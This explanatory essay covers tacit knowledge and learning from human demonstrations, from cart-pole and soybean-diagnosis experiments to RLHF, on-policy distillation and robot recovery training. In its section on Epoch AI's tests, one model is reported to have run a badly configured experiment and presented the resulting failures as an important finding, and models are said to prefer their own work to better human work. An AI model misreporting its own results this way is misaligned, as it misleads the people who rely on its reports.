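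## Knowledge that experts cannot put into words

Experts who give reliable answers may still be unable to explain how they reach them. Polanyi's claim that people know more than they can tell is hard to test because an explanation can fail for several reasons. The expert may be unaware of part of the skill, may describe it in terms a program cannot use, or may have no general rule to report. One way to investigate is to compare what people can say about a skill with what a machine can learn from a record of them using it.

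### Two students who tried to program their own skill

Bratko describes an experiment in which eight students learned to control a simulated cart and pole without knowing what they were controlling. They saw only four bars on a screen, labelled A to D, which showed the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and speed of rotation. The simulator ran at an eighth of normal speed. Each student had 150 attempts to bring the cart to the middle of its track and keep it there for two seconds.

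Two students who had succeeded at least once then tried to write their skill as a program. They thought about what they had been doing, tested ideas on the simulator, and wrote several programs of about 30 lines. After about a week, none of the programs could do the task, though a control engineer can solve the same problem in one line. The best program moved the cart to the middle, but the pole fell when the program tried to slow the cart.

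One of the two, Andrej Zalar, was the student whose recordings a learning program later used to build several working controllers. These controllers were typically much shorter than the programs he had written by hand.

The comparison is less fair than it looks because, by the time Zalar made the recordings, he knew the system was a cart and pole, could watch an animation of it, and was trying to give a clean demonstration. With the same advantages, he might also have written a better program. The controller Bratko examined had not learned Zalar's technique either, since it reversed its push far more often than he did.

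The students gave two reasons for their failure. Some of their decisions were reflexes that they were probably not aware of. They had also relied on things they could put into words, such as how long a variable had been moving in the same direction, but the program they had to write could use only the current values of the four variables.

Bratko therefore tried describing the recordings in terms closer to the students' own. He replaced each number with its sign (positive, negative or zero), added the direction of the previous push, and dropped the moments when nothing had changed. A learning program then produced a decision tree that amounts to a simple strategy:

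- While pushing left, keep pushing left as long as the pole is rotating to the left.
- If the pole leans left but is swinging back up, keep pushing left until it is upright or nearly so.
- Do the same in mirror image when pushing right.

The tree did not specify exactly when to reverse the push. Bratko worked that out through experiments and comparison with the recordings, and found that reversing earlier on one side than on the other made the cart drift along the track. The finished controller moved the cart much as Zalar had, and it still worked when the starting position or the properties of the cart and pole changed. Bratko thought a novice could learn the strategy quickly, but reported no test of this. Zalar's skill was tacit in that he could not state it, though an observer with the right vocabulary could state much of it.

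Crane operators also had difficulty describing their skill. When researchers asked, one gave instructions such as changing the force "a little before" a swing reached its maximum. No program based directly on the operators' instructions worked, but the instructions showed which facts a learning program should use. Sammut proposed that people write a "chairman" program containing the goals that operators can explain. It would call on specialist programs that had learned the movements from recordings.

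### Stated and learned rules for soybean diseases

Diagnosis should be easier to put into words than balancing a pole, since a specialist has time to think and already uses words for the symptoms. Ryszard Michalski and Richard Chilausky tested this on soybean diseases in *Learning by Being Told and Learning from Examples* (1980). They wrote one set of rules from plant pathologists' descriptions of how they diagnosed each disease, and a learning program produced another set from a few hundred cases that pathologists had diagnosed.

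Michalski, Davis and colleagues reported results for 340 cases in *A Computer-Based Advisory System for Diagnosing Soybean Diseases in Illinois* (1983):

| Result | Rules stated by experts | Rules learned from cases |
|---|---|---|
| Correct disease ranked first | 71.8% | 97.6% |
| Correct disease among those suggested | 96.9% | 100% |
| Average number of diseases suggested | 2.9 | 2.6 |

The learned rules came from pathologists' own diagnoses, so the result means that those diagnoses contained information missing from the stated rules. It is not evidence of expertise that the pathologists lacked. The stated rules nearly always listed the right disease but often did not rank it first. Dawes similarly found that experts are better at choosing what information to consider than at combining it.

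In this case, however, the researchers had decided how to combine the conditions. They divided the experts' conditions for each disease into main and supporting ones, and scored a case by:

score = 0.8 × average for the main conditions + 0.2 × average for the supporting conditions

In one of their examples, a crop has mildew on the upper surface of its leaves in August, with normal rainfall and temperature. It meets all three main conditions for powdery mildew and one of the two supporting ones, which gives 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.9. It also meets half of the supporting conditions for downy mildew and six of the seven main ones, failing only the condition that the mildew is on the lower surface, which gives 0.79. The program suggests any disease that scores within 0.2 of the highest score, so it suggests both. A pathologist might consider the failed condition almost decisive, but the formula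 gives it no more weight than normal rainfall. Some of the gap between the two sets of rules may therefore come from the formula rather than from knowledge the experts could not put into words.

The learned rules were also less like explanations. One condition that led to a diagnosis of purple seed stain was that the leaves were normal and the seeds were abnormal but of normal size. The condition didn't include the colour purple. Such a rule can separate the diseases in one collection of cases, but it could easily fail if a new disease also affected only the seeds.

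The exact size of the gap is also uncertain because Marion Edwards could not reproduce the results for the experts' rules by hand, even for simple rules, according to a note that Bloedorn (1992) passed on in *Soybean data explanation*. The public version of the data was probably not the one Michalski and Chilausky had used. In 144 cases, it recorded a plant as both having a normal stem and having fallen over, probably because someone had reversed the codes for yes and no. Correcting this and other contradictions made little difference to Edwards's own results. For one leaf disease, the experts' rule required normal or heavy rain and the learned rule required normal or light rain. Edwards could not tell which was right, because two versions of the data disagreed in the same way.

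### Reasons that depend on the case

Paul Compton and Bob Jansen offered an explanation for why good diagnosticians might state poor rules. They had worked on an expert system that interpreted thyroid blood tests in Sydney. In *A Philosophical Basis for Knowledge Acquisition* (1990), they argued that experts justify a conclusion rather than report how they reached it, and that the justification depends on the context in which they give it.

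A doctor explaining a diagnosis of overactive thyroid to a student might point to a high hormone level. If a colleague suspected that pregnancy had raised the level, the doctor would point to a result that pregnancy could not explain. Both reasons are sound answers to the person asking, but a knowledge engineer who wrote down either one as a general rule would soon find cases where it failed. The doctor would then add a condition, and later another, even though they had not hidden or forgotten anything.

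Unlike Feigenbaum and Polanyi, Compton and Jansen argue that there may be no general rule in the expert's head to uncover. In their account, the expert makes up a reason good enough to distinguish this case from the alternatives under discussion.

Compton and Jansen's remedy was to keep each reason in its context, using a method called ripple-down rules:

1. The program gives a wrong conclusion, and the expert supplies the right one.
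2. The program shows the expert the earlier case that led to the rule it has just used.
3. The expert picks out a feature that distinguishes the new case from the earlier one.
4. The program stores this as an exception, which it checks only when the earlier rule has already applied.

Experts can add an exception without understanding the rest of the program because it affects only the cases that reach it, whereas a new rule in MYCIN could affect any conclusion. The drawback is that an expert may have to enter the same knowledge in several places.

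If Compton and Jansen are right, a program should learn well from records of cases and experts' conclusions about them, as the soybean program did. Records of experts' explanations would be less reliable, because a reason adequate in one conversation may be wrong in another.

### Knowledge that belongs to a community

The methods described so far are ways of finding knowledge in one person's head or hands. Diana Forsythe, an anthropologist who observed people building expert systems, thought this was a mistake. In *Engineering Knowledge* (1993), she reported that knowledge engineers treated knowledge as a stable thing that an individual possessed and could hand over. They relied on interviews, often with a single expert, and seldom watched the expert do the job. Anthropologists had long known that people's accounts of their work are incomplete and sometimes wrong.

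Forsythe argued that this approach left out the social side of the work and much of what the experts took for granted. A hospital doctor, for example, may know which colleague to ask about an odd result and which laboratory's readings to doubt. The doctor might never mention this when asked how to diagnose a disease, although it affects the diagnosis.

Her criticism applies to recordings too, because somebody has to decide what to record. The flight simulator logged every movement of the controls but not what the pilot intended. A recording of a telephone call misses the question the worker whispered to the person at the next desk. If Forsythe is right, a program trained on records will do well within the limits its designers had in mind and fail when the job depends on something they left out.

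Harry Collins, a sociologist of science, studied how such knowledge passes between people. In *The TEA Set* (1974), he followed laboratories trying to build a new kind of laser. He found no one who had succeeded using only published articles. The successful builders had all been in contact with someone who already had a working laser, and even that did not guarantee success. Some builders had kept an electrical lead short by copying an existing design, without knowing that its length mattered.

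In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), Collins gave several reasons why knowledge might go unstated. Some of it could be written down, but nobody has taken the trouble or noticed that a reader needs it, as with the electrical lead. Some is bodily skill, such as balancing on a bicycle. Collins saw no reason in principle why a machine could not have both kinds. He thought riding in traffic was different, because it depends on conventions that vary between places and change over time, such as when a glance at a driver means "go ahead". People learn these by living among others who follow them.

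On this view, a program can learn to balance from recordings, but its knowledge of traffic will be only as good as the conventions in the recordings and will go out of date as those conventions change. What CAP, the calendar assistant, had learned went out of date each time a semester ended.

Language models make Collins's prediction harder to apply, because their training text includes an enormous amount of what communities have written to and about one another. Collins held that a person can learn to talk like an expert through long conversation with experts, without practising the skill. A model might similarly learn many conventions from text. If so, we would expect it to do better on conventions that people discuss at length in writing than on habits that people in a particular office learn by working there.

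### Recognising good work and describing it

RLHF does not require experts to explain their skill. It assumes that people can recognise good work even when they cannot specify it, as the researchers did when they chose between clips of a simulated backflip. Comparisons also do not include people's reasons, so they cannot preserve a bad explanation.

A reward model still has to infer what people's choices had in common, and it may infer something other than what they meant, as when OpenAI's summarisation model learned to copy whole sentences. The labellers in that project also worked from written instructions, so RLHF in practice combined tacit judgments with rules that the researchers could state.

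Rubrics rely more heavily on what experts can state, as the interviews of the 1970s did. But MYCIN's experts had to supply rules that would hold for any patient, while the doctors who worked on HealthBench wrote many of their criteria for a single conversation. They were saying what mattered in one case, which is what Compton and Jansen believed experts do well.

A doctor who writes a rubric in advance must still imagine how a reply could go wrong. With ripple-down rules, the expert gives a reason only after a mistake has appeared and can see what needs ruling out. Developers could use rubrics similarly by asking specialists to review high-scoring replies and add a criterion whenever they find a bad one. This would take more of the specialists' time, and it would work only for faults they could both recognise and describe.

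### What call-centre records taught new workers

The best evidence that records can pass on workplace skills nobody has put into words comes from a call centre. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support agents at a software company. The agents answered customers in typed chats, and an AI assistant suggested replies they could use, edit or ignore. Its developers had trained it on past chats, each labelled with its outcome and whether the agent was a top performer.

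The company introduced the assistant to different agents at different times, so the researchers could compare agents who had it with agents who did not have it yet. The assistant increased the number of problems agents solved per hour by 15 per cent on average. Newer and less skilled agents became faster and gave better service. The most experienced and skilled agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their service fell slightly.

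This is what we would expect if the assistant had picked up the best agents' habits, which those agents had not needed to explain, and passed them on. Two other findings support that explanation. The less skilled agents' messages became more like those of the more skilled, and agents who had used the assistant kept some of their improvement when it was temporarily unavailable.

The study does not show that the assistant learned everything the best agents knew. The assistant was built on a general language model and could also point agents to technical documents, so part of the improvement may have come from clearer writing or quicker access to facts. Agents could also reject bad suggestions. Typed support suits learning from records unusually well, because the chat contains nearly everything the customer and the agent say to each other, and the company can see whether the problem was solved.

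### Epoch AI's test against staff standards

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, tested whether models could meet the standards it sets for its own staff. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe the October round in *The Epoch Brief*. Six models attempted 11 tasks covering graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, data-centre research and experiment design. Each model received about as much background as a new employee would get, plus its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

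In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the rubric items on average. They explain that this would still count as failure, because Epoch would reject or revise such work from a person. The models did better at coding and data analysis than at picking up patterns from examples or exercising judgment. For instance, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphics but produced a cluttered chart, while an Epoch designer made a clean, simple one. GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment with an output limit so low that 22 per cent of runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing.

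In November 2026, Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* reported that none of six models had met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent. In the research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, so asking them to check their own work would not have reliably fixed these problems.

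The cluttered chart fits Forsythe's and Collins's accounts quite well, because a house style is a local convention and the examples show the result without the discussions that led to it. The experiment with the low limit is harder to explain that way, since any careful researcher could state the rule it broke. Epoch's graders could also list what was wrong with the models' work, so much of the standard could be put into words once there was something to criticise. The failures are therefore evidence of poor judgment, but only some are evidence that the missing knowledge was tacit.

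The call-centre study and Epoch's test are compatible, because one measured how much an assistant helped people and the other whether a model could replace them. Suggestions that are usually right can save a support agent a lot of work, but a report with the same share of mistakes still needs someone to find and fix them. Support work also leaves a fuller record, because agents handle many similar problems and leave a transcript of each, while a finished research report contains little trace of the ideas its writers rejected.

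Most tests of AI at work give models more explicit instructions than an employee would get. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reviewed three of these tests and found that the tasks were well defined and relatively self-contained, so high scores would not imply that AI could do a whole job. To make a task self-contained, its author has to write down what an employee would normally learn from colleagues. Writing this down removes much of the difficulty that Forsythe and Collins described.

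Models can nevertheless do a growing range of work to an employer's standard. Epoch removed a basic charting task from its October test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If the October and November rounds are comparable, the leading Claude model's score rose by 17 points in about a month. Such fast improvement would be surprising if the remaining failures all came from knowledge that only people who worked at Epoch could acquire.

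## Which lessons were forgotten and which were rediscovered

Forsythe and Collins had written about unspoken local conventions decades before a language model made a cluttered chart for Epoch. Several other failures in this history also recurred long after someone had described them in print. For example, Sammut and colleagues reported the reversed thrust rule in 1992, and Pomerleau was asking for examples of recovery as early as 1988. A repeated mistake doesn't prove that later researchers had forgotten the earlier work.

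By a strict test, a lesson was forgotten only if it was in print, later researchers met the same problem without using or citing it, and their work suffered as a result. If a lesson fails this test, researchers may have carried it forward with credit, rediscovered it on their own with little harm to their work, or known about it but set it aside because collecting more data looked cheaper than acting on it.

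Reference lists help only partly with the second condition, because a researcher can pick up an idea from a colleague or a survey without citing the original, and can cite a paper without using its ideas.

### Compounding error in language models

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. In ordinary training, the earlier tokens come from a finished text, but when the model writes by itself, they come from its own output. An early mistake can therefore lead to a context that its training never covered. Ross and Bagnell had analysed this problem for programs that learn to drive and play games.

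In *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015) proposed a remedy. Before each token in training, the program randomly chooses whether the model is given the correct previous token or one it produced itself. The correct token is more likely to be chosen at first, and becomes less likely as training goes on. In an image captioning test, a standard score for overlap with human captions rose from 28.8 to 30.6. A model given only its own tokens from the start scored 11.2, because it had trouble learning the task.

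Bengio and colleagues had not forgotten the lesson, since they acknowledged that researchers in control and reinforcement learning had already noticed the mismatch. But their remedy, scheduled sampling, left out an important part of DAgger, in which the expert says what to do in the learner's new situation. Scheduled sampling keeps the original caption as the correct answer. Suppose the caption begins "a dog runs" and the model has written "a brown". The sensible next word is "dog", but the training target is still "runs".

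Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-policy Distillation of Language Models*, came much closer to DAgger. In distillation, a small "student" model learns from a larger "teacher", usually from a fixed collection of texts. Their method works as follows:

1. The student writes its own answer to a prompt.
2. At every point in that answer, the teacher gives its own probabilities for the next token.
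3. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

The teacher had about 3 billion parameters and the students between 77 million and 800 million. In summarization, the students improved on average 2.1 times as much as they did with the usual methods. The figure was 1.7 times for translation and 1.9 times for arithmetic. The smallest student learned more about summarization from 5 per cent of the articles, with no human-written summaries, than from the whole collection under a standard method.

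Agarwal and colleagues cite both Pomerleau and DAgger. They report that most earlier work on distillation had not made the connection with imitation learning, apart from a 2020 paper whose method trained the student model partly on its own outputs. Distillation research nearly meets the test, since the lesson was in print, most researchers did not use it, and their student models were weaker than they could have been. However, this account of the earlier work comes from researchers who were proposing to replace its methods.

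The idea then spread quickly. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* explains the method in terms of compounding error and concludes that a student must learn to recover from its own mistakes. According to *When Teacher Guidance Misleads* (2026), the developers of the Chinese models Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5 have all adopted the method. Distillation also avoids much of the effort DAgger required from experts, because a teacher model can label every token of every answer.

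### Reversed causes in driving

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) explained why more information can make a clone worse. In its example, a car's camera records both the road and a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A network trained on the recordings can predict braking almost perfectly from the light. But when the network drives, the light stays off until the car brakes, so the car may never brake for a pedestrian. A network trained with the dashboard covered has less information but drives better. The light is an effect of braking, as the aircraft's speed was an effect of thrust in *Learning to Fly*.

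They tested the idea by adding the expert's previous action to a clone's input. In the video game Pong, for example, they printed it as a small number on the screen. The clone trained with the number was better at predicting the expert's moves in new recordings but scored fewer points when it played. They also reproduced results from another group's driving experiment in a realistic video game. A network given the car's past positions predicted the driver's actions better than one without them, but it drove little more than half as far and had nearly twice as many collisions on average, though the number of collisions varied widely.

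Their remedy was to test which inputs mattered. They trained one network that could act with any selection of its inputs hidden. The program then tried different selections and kept the one that earned the highest total reward. With 30 inputs there are more than a billion possible selections, so the program estimated each input's contribution separately. On two simple control tasks, it identified the true causes within a few tens of attempts. Another version queried an expert about situations in which different selections led to different actions. It worked on the control tasks but not on the video games.

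De Haan and colleagues list 58 references, including Widrow and Smith's 1964 paper, DAgger and Pomerleau's ALVINN, but not *Learning to Fly*. They describe their work as the first, as far as they know, to directly address the neglect of cause and effect in imitation learning. The claim is reasonable, because in *Learning to Fly* Sammut and colleagues had reported one faulty rule, the thrust rule, without a general explanation or a remedy that removed the problem. Still, anyone who knew about that rule would have had a warning 27 years earlier.

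Other researchers could have benefited from that warning. De Haan and colleagues cite three driving projects, published between 2006 and 2019, in which giving a network a history of recent events made it drive worse. None of the three teams attributed the result specifically to confusing causes with effects. This is the strongest candidate for a forgotten lesson among the five cases, although the evidence that the 1992 paper would have helped is indirect.

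The move from decision trees to neural networks may also have made the fault harder to notice. Sammut's group could spot the faulty rule by reading their trees, but developers can't read a neural network in this way and may see only that it drives badly.

After 2019 the problem had a name, and other researchers began to build on the work. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) focuses on a very common form of it, in which a clone repeats the previous action. If a driver holds the wheel still 95 per cent of the time, a policy that never changes the steering will match the driver 95 per cent of the time but fail at every bend.

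### Missing recoveries in robot training

Developers now train many robots on recordings of people steering them by remote control. In *RaC*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) examined a 1 per cent sample of DROID, a widely used collection of such recordings. They distinguished a recovery, in which the robot backs up to a familiar position, from a correction, in which it completes the step from where it is. Like Sammut's good pilots, the operators seldom demonstrated either. Only 3.68 per cent of the recordings contained a recovery, and 16.58 per cent contained a correction.

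Hu and colleagues had an operator watch the robot and take over when it was about to fail. The operator first backed the robot up, then completed the step, which ended the attempt. Backing up should be easier to learn than the step itself, because a robot can retreat to many positions but a hanger fits into a collar in only a few ways. Backing up also lets the robot try again. If each attempt succeeds 60 per cent of the time and the robot can always back out of a failure, it will succeed within three attempts about 94 per cent of the time (1 − 0.4³).

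With five hours of data, Hu and colleagues' robot hung up a shirt in 78.3 per cent of 60 trials. Another group's robot had reached 75 per cent after 5,345 ordinary demonstrations, which took about 89 hours. The robots were different, and 60 trials are too few to show that Hu's was more reliable, but the difference in the amount of data is much larger. When Hu and colleagues compared the two approaches on their own robot, theirs needed at most half as much data as ordinary demonstrations.

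They cite DAgger but not Sammut, Michie or Pomerleau, so they had learned the lesson from a later source and it was not strictly forgotten. The large collections of demonstrations are harder to explain, since DAgger was well known by then. Hu and colleagues say that universities and companies had bet on greatly expanding the supply of demonstrations. The most likely explanation is that developers expected quantity to make up for the missing recoveries, in which case they set the lesson aside.

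Several groups have since returned to corrections. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the company Physical Intelligence that learned from demonstrations, its own attempts and an operator's interventions. On some of the hardest tasks, the additional training more than doubled the robot's throughput and roughly halved its failures. The robot made espresso for 13 hours without stopping. *PACER* (2026) describes a robot that takes computers apart. Its training started with 710 demonstrations, followed by 350 recorded attempts by the robot. After most kinds of failure or near miss, an operator immediately showed how to continue from that position.

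This work has exposed a weakness in DAgger, which assumes that the expert's advice is always right. Humanoid robots are so awkward to control remotely that operators' corrections can be hesitant or wrong. According to *ROVE* (2026), a robot can learn these faults if it treats every correction as expert work. Its method instead estimates how much each part of a recording advances the task, and uses this to learn from recordings of uneven quality.

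Late corrections can cause another problem, because a robot that only sees mistakes followed by recoveries might learn to make the mistakes as well as recover from them. In *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (2026), operators could see the movement a robot was about to make and intervene before it went wrong. The resulting policies made far fewer unnecessary recovery movements than policies trained on corrections that came after a mistake. This need not conflict with Hu's results, since a robot can need to know how to back out of a failure without needing to do so on every attempt.

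Corrections may not always need to come from a person. *RoboRecover* (2026), a test of how well robots recover after going off course, found that one policy could often escape from situations where another failed. Its researchers used these successful escapes to train a separate policy that took over for 30 steps before handing back control.

### Advice that changes users' choices

CAP's users saw its suggestions before they filled in a meeting's details, so the calendar partly recorded the program's own advice. Mitchell's group raised this problem in 1994, but only in a footnote. Chatbot developers face a similar problem when they train on feedback from users of a released model. People can rate only the answers they receive, and they may come to like the style they are used to.

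Lambert and colleagues warned in 2023 that adjusting a popular model to its users' reactions can create a complicated feedback loop, in which useful abilities come and go as training is repeated. They also discussed indirect signs of satisfaction, such as how long someone stays on a page or whether they ask the same question again. A repeated question is a reasonable sign of a bad answer, but a model trained to avoid repeated questions may learn to give answers that discourage people from asking again.

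Lambert and colleagues connect the problem with a large body of research on recommendation systems, which also influence the choices they learn from, so the lesson survived through a different field. It is much harder to say whether chatbot developers ignored it. Companies rarely cite research when they explain a faulty release, so a missing reference to CAP would be very weak evidence. OpenAI's account of the withdrawn GPT-4o update doesn't measure how much users' tastes had adapted to earlier versions. This case doesn't meet the test because there is no evidence of neglect or of a resulting loss.

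The problem is also harder to measure in a chatbot. CAP's developers could have hidden its suggestions for a random tenth of meetings and compared those entries with the rest. A chatbot's users have nothing to rate until it answers, so its developers would have to compare people who have used different versions, or track the same people's ratings over time.

### Correct answers and preferred answers

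LEAP stored its knowledge of which designs would work apart from its rules for choosing among them. RLHF combines the two in a single score. InstructGPT's labellers had to weigh accuracy, usefulness and tone together when they ranked answers, and the reward model learned from those rankings. If being correct adds 1 point to an answer's score and a pleasant tone adds 1.5, a pleasant wrong answer scores higher than a blunt correct one. A system arranged like LEAP would reject the wrong answer first and consider tone only among the answers that remained.

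Developers partly restored this separation when they began to use verifiers. DeepSeek probably arrived at the idea independently, because its reason was different. It was concerned that a model in training might learn to exploit a reward model, whereas LEAP's designers were concerned about one person's taste.

LEAP could be used to assess both whether a circuit worked and whether a designer would prefer it to another, whereas DeepSeek tested for correctness mainly in mathematics and programming and for preference in most other requests. A general answer could therefore earn a high reward for its style even if it contained a false statement that could have been checked.

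Combining the two questions may have caused problems for RLHF, since raters' preferences for agreement and for truth went into the same score. But LEAP could separate the questions only because it could use the laws of logic to answer the first. Nobody had anything comparable for most chatbot requests in 2022, so the 1985 paper would have given RLHF's developers the principle but not a way to apply it.

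### Assumptions that RLHF inherited

Developers can also adopt an idea without the doubts that once accompanied it. Lambert and colleagues traced the history of RLHF through philosophy, economics, psychology and control engineering, looking for beliefs that had carried over from one field to another. They distinguished *assumptions*, which earlier theories state openly, from *presumptions*, which researchers adopt in practice without necessarily stating them.

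They list four assumptions:

- People have preferences and goals.
- All preferences and goals can be measured as numbers.
- A higher reward means better behaviour.
- A best solution exists.

The six presumptions are more specific to current practice. They include that comparisons between pairs of answers adequately represent human values, that one model can represent many users by combining their preferences, and that a reward function stays just as useful when people's preferences change. Another is that a reward model contains only the preferences in the data collected for it. This seems especially doubtful, because developers usually build a reward model from a language model that has already learned from an enormous amount of text.

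The assumptions are easier to defend in control engineering, which has clear measures of success, than in conversation. Some economists also doubt that anyone can measure preferences accurately, partly because people have preferences about their own preferences. For example, a smoker may wish they didn't want cigarettes.

Lambert and colleagues also observe that papers on RLHF seldom mention inverse reinforcement learning, although both methods infer a reward function from what people do. They attribute this mainly to engineering, because developers found a procedure that worked reliably and kept building on it. They don't count citations, so "seldom" is their impression of the literature.

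Armstrong and Mindermann warned that a system learning from people can mistake their biases for their goals. The same warning applies when labellers treat copied text as a sign of accuracy. RLHF's developers ignored the research on inverse reinforcement learning, but it is not clear that they lost much, because it offered no general solution. Closer attention to it might still have made them quicker to suspect that a reward model had learned a bias.

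### Whether scale removed the old problems

Some old failures may have become less serious because models and datasets are much larger. A network trained on millions of situations meets fewer unfamiliar ones. In de Haan's experiments, clones given the previous action as an input sometimes caught up when they had many more demonstrations, but in other cases they failed completely. Language researchers have also disagreed about how much the mismatch between training and use matters. Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2019 paper arguing that it may not be critical, and several later ones that found it led to poor text.

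Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, made the most careful theoretical case for ordinary cloning. Let *T* be the number of steps in a task, *R* the largest possible total reward, *n* the number of demonstrations and *N* the number of policies the learner can choose from. Apart from constants, the standard analysis limits the learner's shortfall to:

*R* × *T* × log *N* ÷ *n*

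Foster and colleagues proved that the limit can instead be:

*R* × log *N* ÷ *n*

If every step can earn up to 1 point, *R* equals *T*. The shortfall then grows at most in proportion to the length of the task rather than to its square. This matches the best general guarantee for DAgger, even though the learner never queries the expert.

A simplified example shows why length need not matter more than this. Suppose a learner has 1,000 candidate policies, one of which is exactly the expert's, and keeps one that agrees with all of 100 recorded drives. A policy that departs from the expert somewhere in at least 10 per cent of drives will agree with every recording with probability at most 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003. With 1,000 candidates, the probability that any such policy agrees with every recording is less than 3 per cent. The learner will therefore almost certainly drive exactly like the expert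 on more than 90 per cent of drives, whether a drive has 100 steps or 10,000.

The result depends on several conditions:

- The learner must be able to represent the expert's policy exactly.
- It must use the same policy throughout the task, rather than a separate one for each step.
- Its training must penalise it by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the expert's action, which is also how developers usually train language models.
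- The expert must always do the same thing in the same situation.

People often break the last condition by acting partly at random. Foster and colleagues proved that, with such experts, error can unavoidably grow with the square of the task's length unless the task makes it reasonably easy to recover from a bad action. People also break the first condition when they act on something the recording leaves out, such as a pilot's intention to turn.

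Foster and colleagues tested the theory on a simulated walking robot and a video game, and found that the clones did no worse on longer tasks. The experts in these tests were programs, which fit the theory better than a person would. The results for generating text were less clear. The researchers accept that cloning is probably unstable in practice and that asking an expert probably helps, and say that existing theory is too coarse to explain why.

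*Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, its title a pointed reply, is the source of the 2026 result for experts who give some corrupted answers. The two results are compatible because they assume different things about the expert, and most human demonstrators are closer to the unreliable one.

Recent robots support the view that more demonstrations help but are not enough. Physical Intelligence trained its system on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations before the robot practised any particular task, and this helped make the later practice possible. But the robot still improved greatly with practice. More recordings of clean performances can make a robot stray less often while teaching it little about how to recover when it does.

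### Why some lessons spread and others did not

Differences in vocabulary are one likely reason lessons were forgotten. Roboticists write about compounding error or distributional shift, while language researchers call much the same problem exposure bias. Someone who searches for one term can easily miss work that uses another. Lambert and colleagues point out that the fields that study preferences also developed their own terms. In reinforcement learning, for instance, a "value" is an estimate of future reward, but in ordinary speech it is often a moral principle.

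Researchers in different fields also consider different methods normal. Agarwal and colleagues note that asking an expert about situations the learner itself had reached was popular in robotics but unusual in language model distillation. Changes of technique within a field can have a similar effect. De Haan's list includes work on neural networks from 1964 and 1989 but leaves out the 1992 work on decision trees. One list is weak evidence, but researchers who work with neural networks have an obvious reason to look for earlier work on them.

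Publication venue explains less, because *Learning to Fly* appeared at an international machine learning conference, where the people who might have used it could find it. But its thrust rule was a small detail in a paper about building an autopilot, and CAP's warning was a footnote. De Haan and colleagues also cite two surveys of learning from demonstration, published in 2009 and 2017. Researchers often learn about older work from surveys, which usually report a paper's method and main result but not details like the thrust rule.
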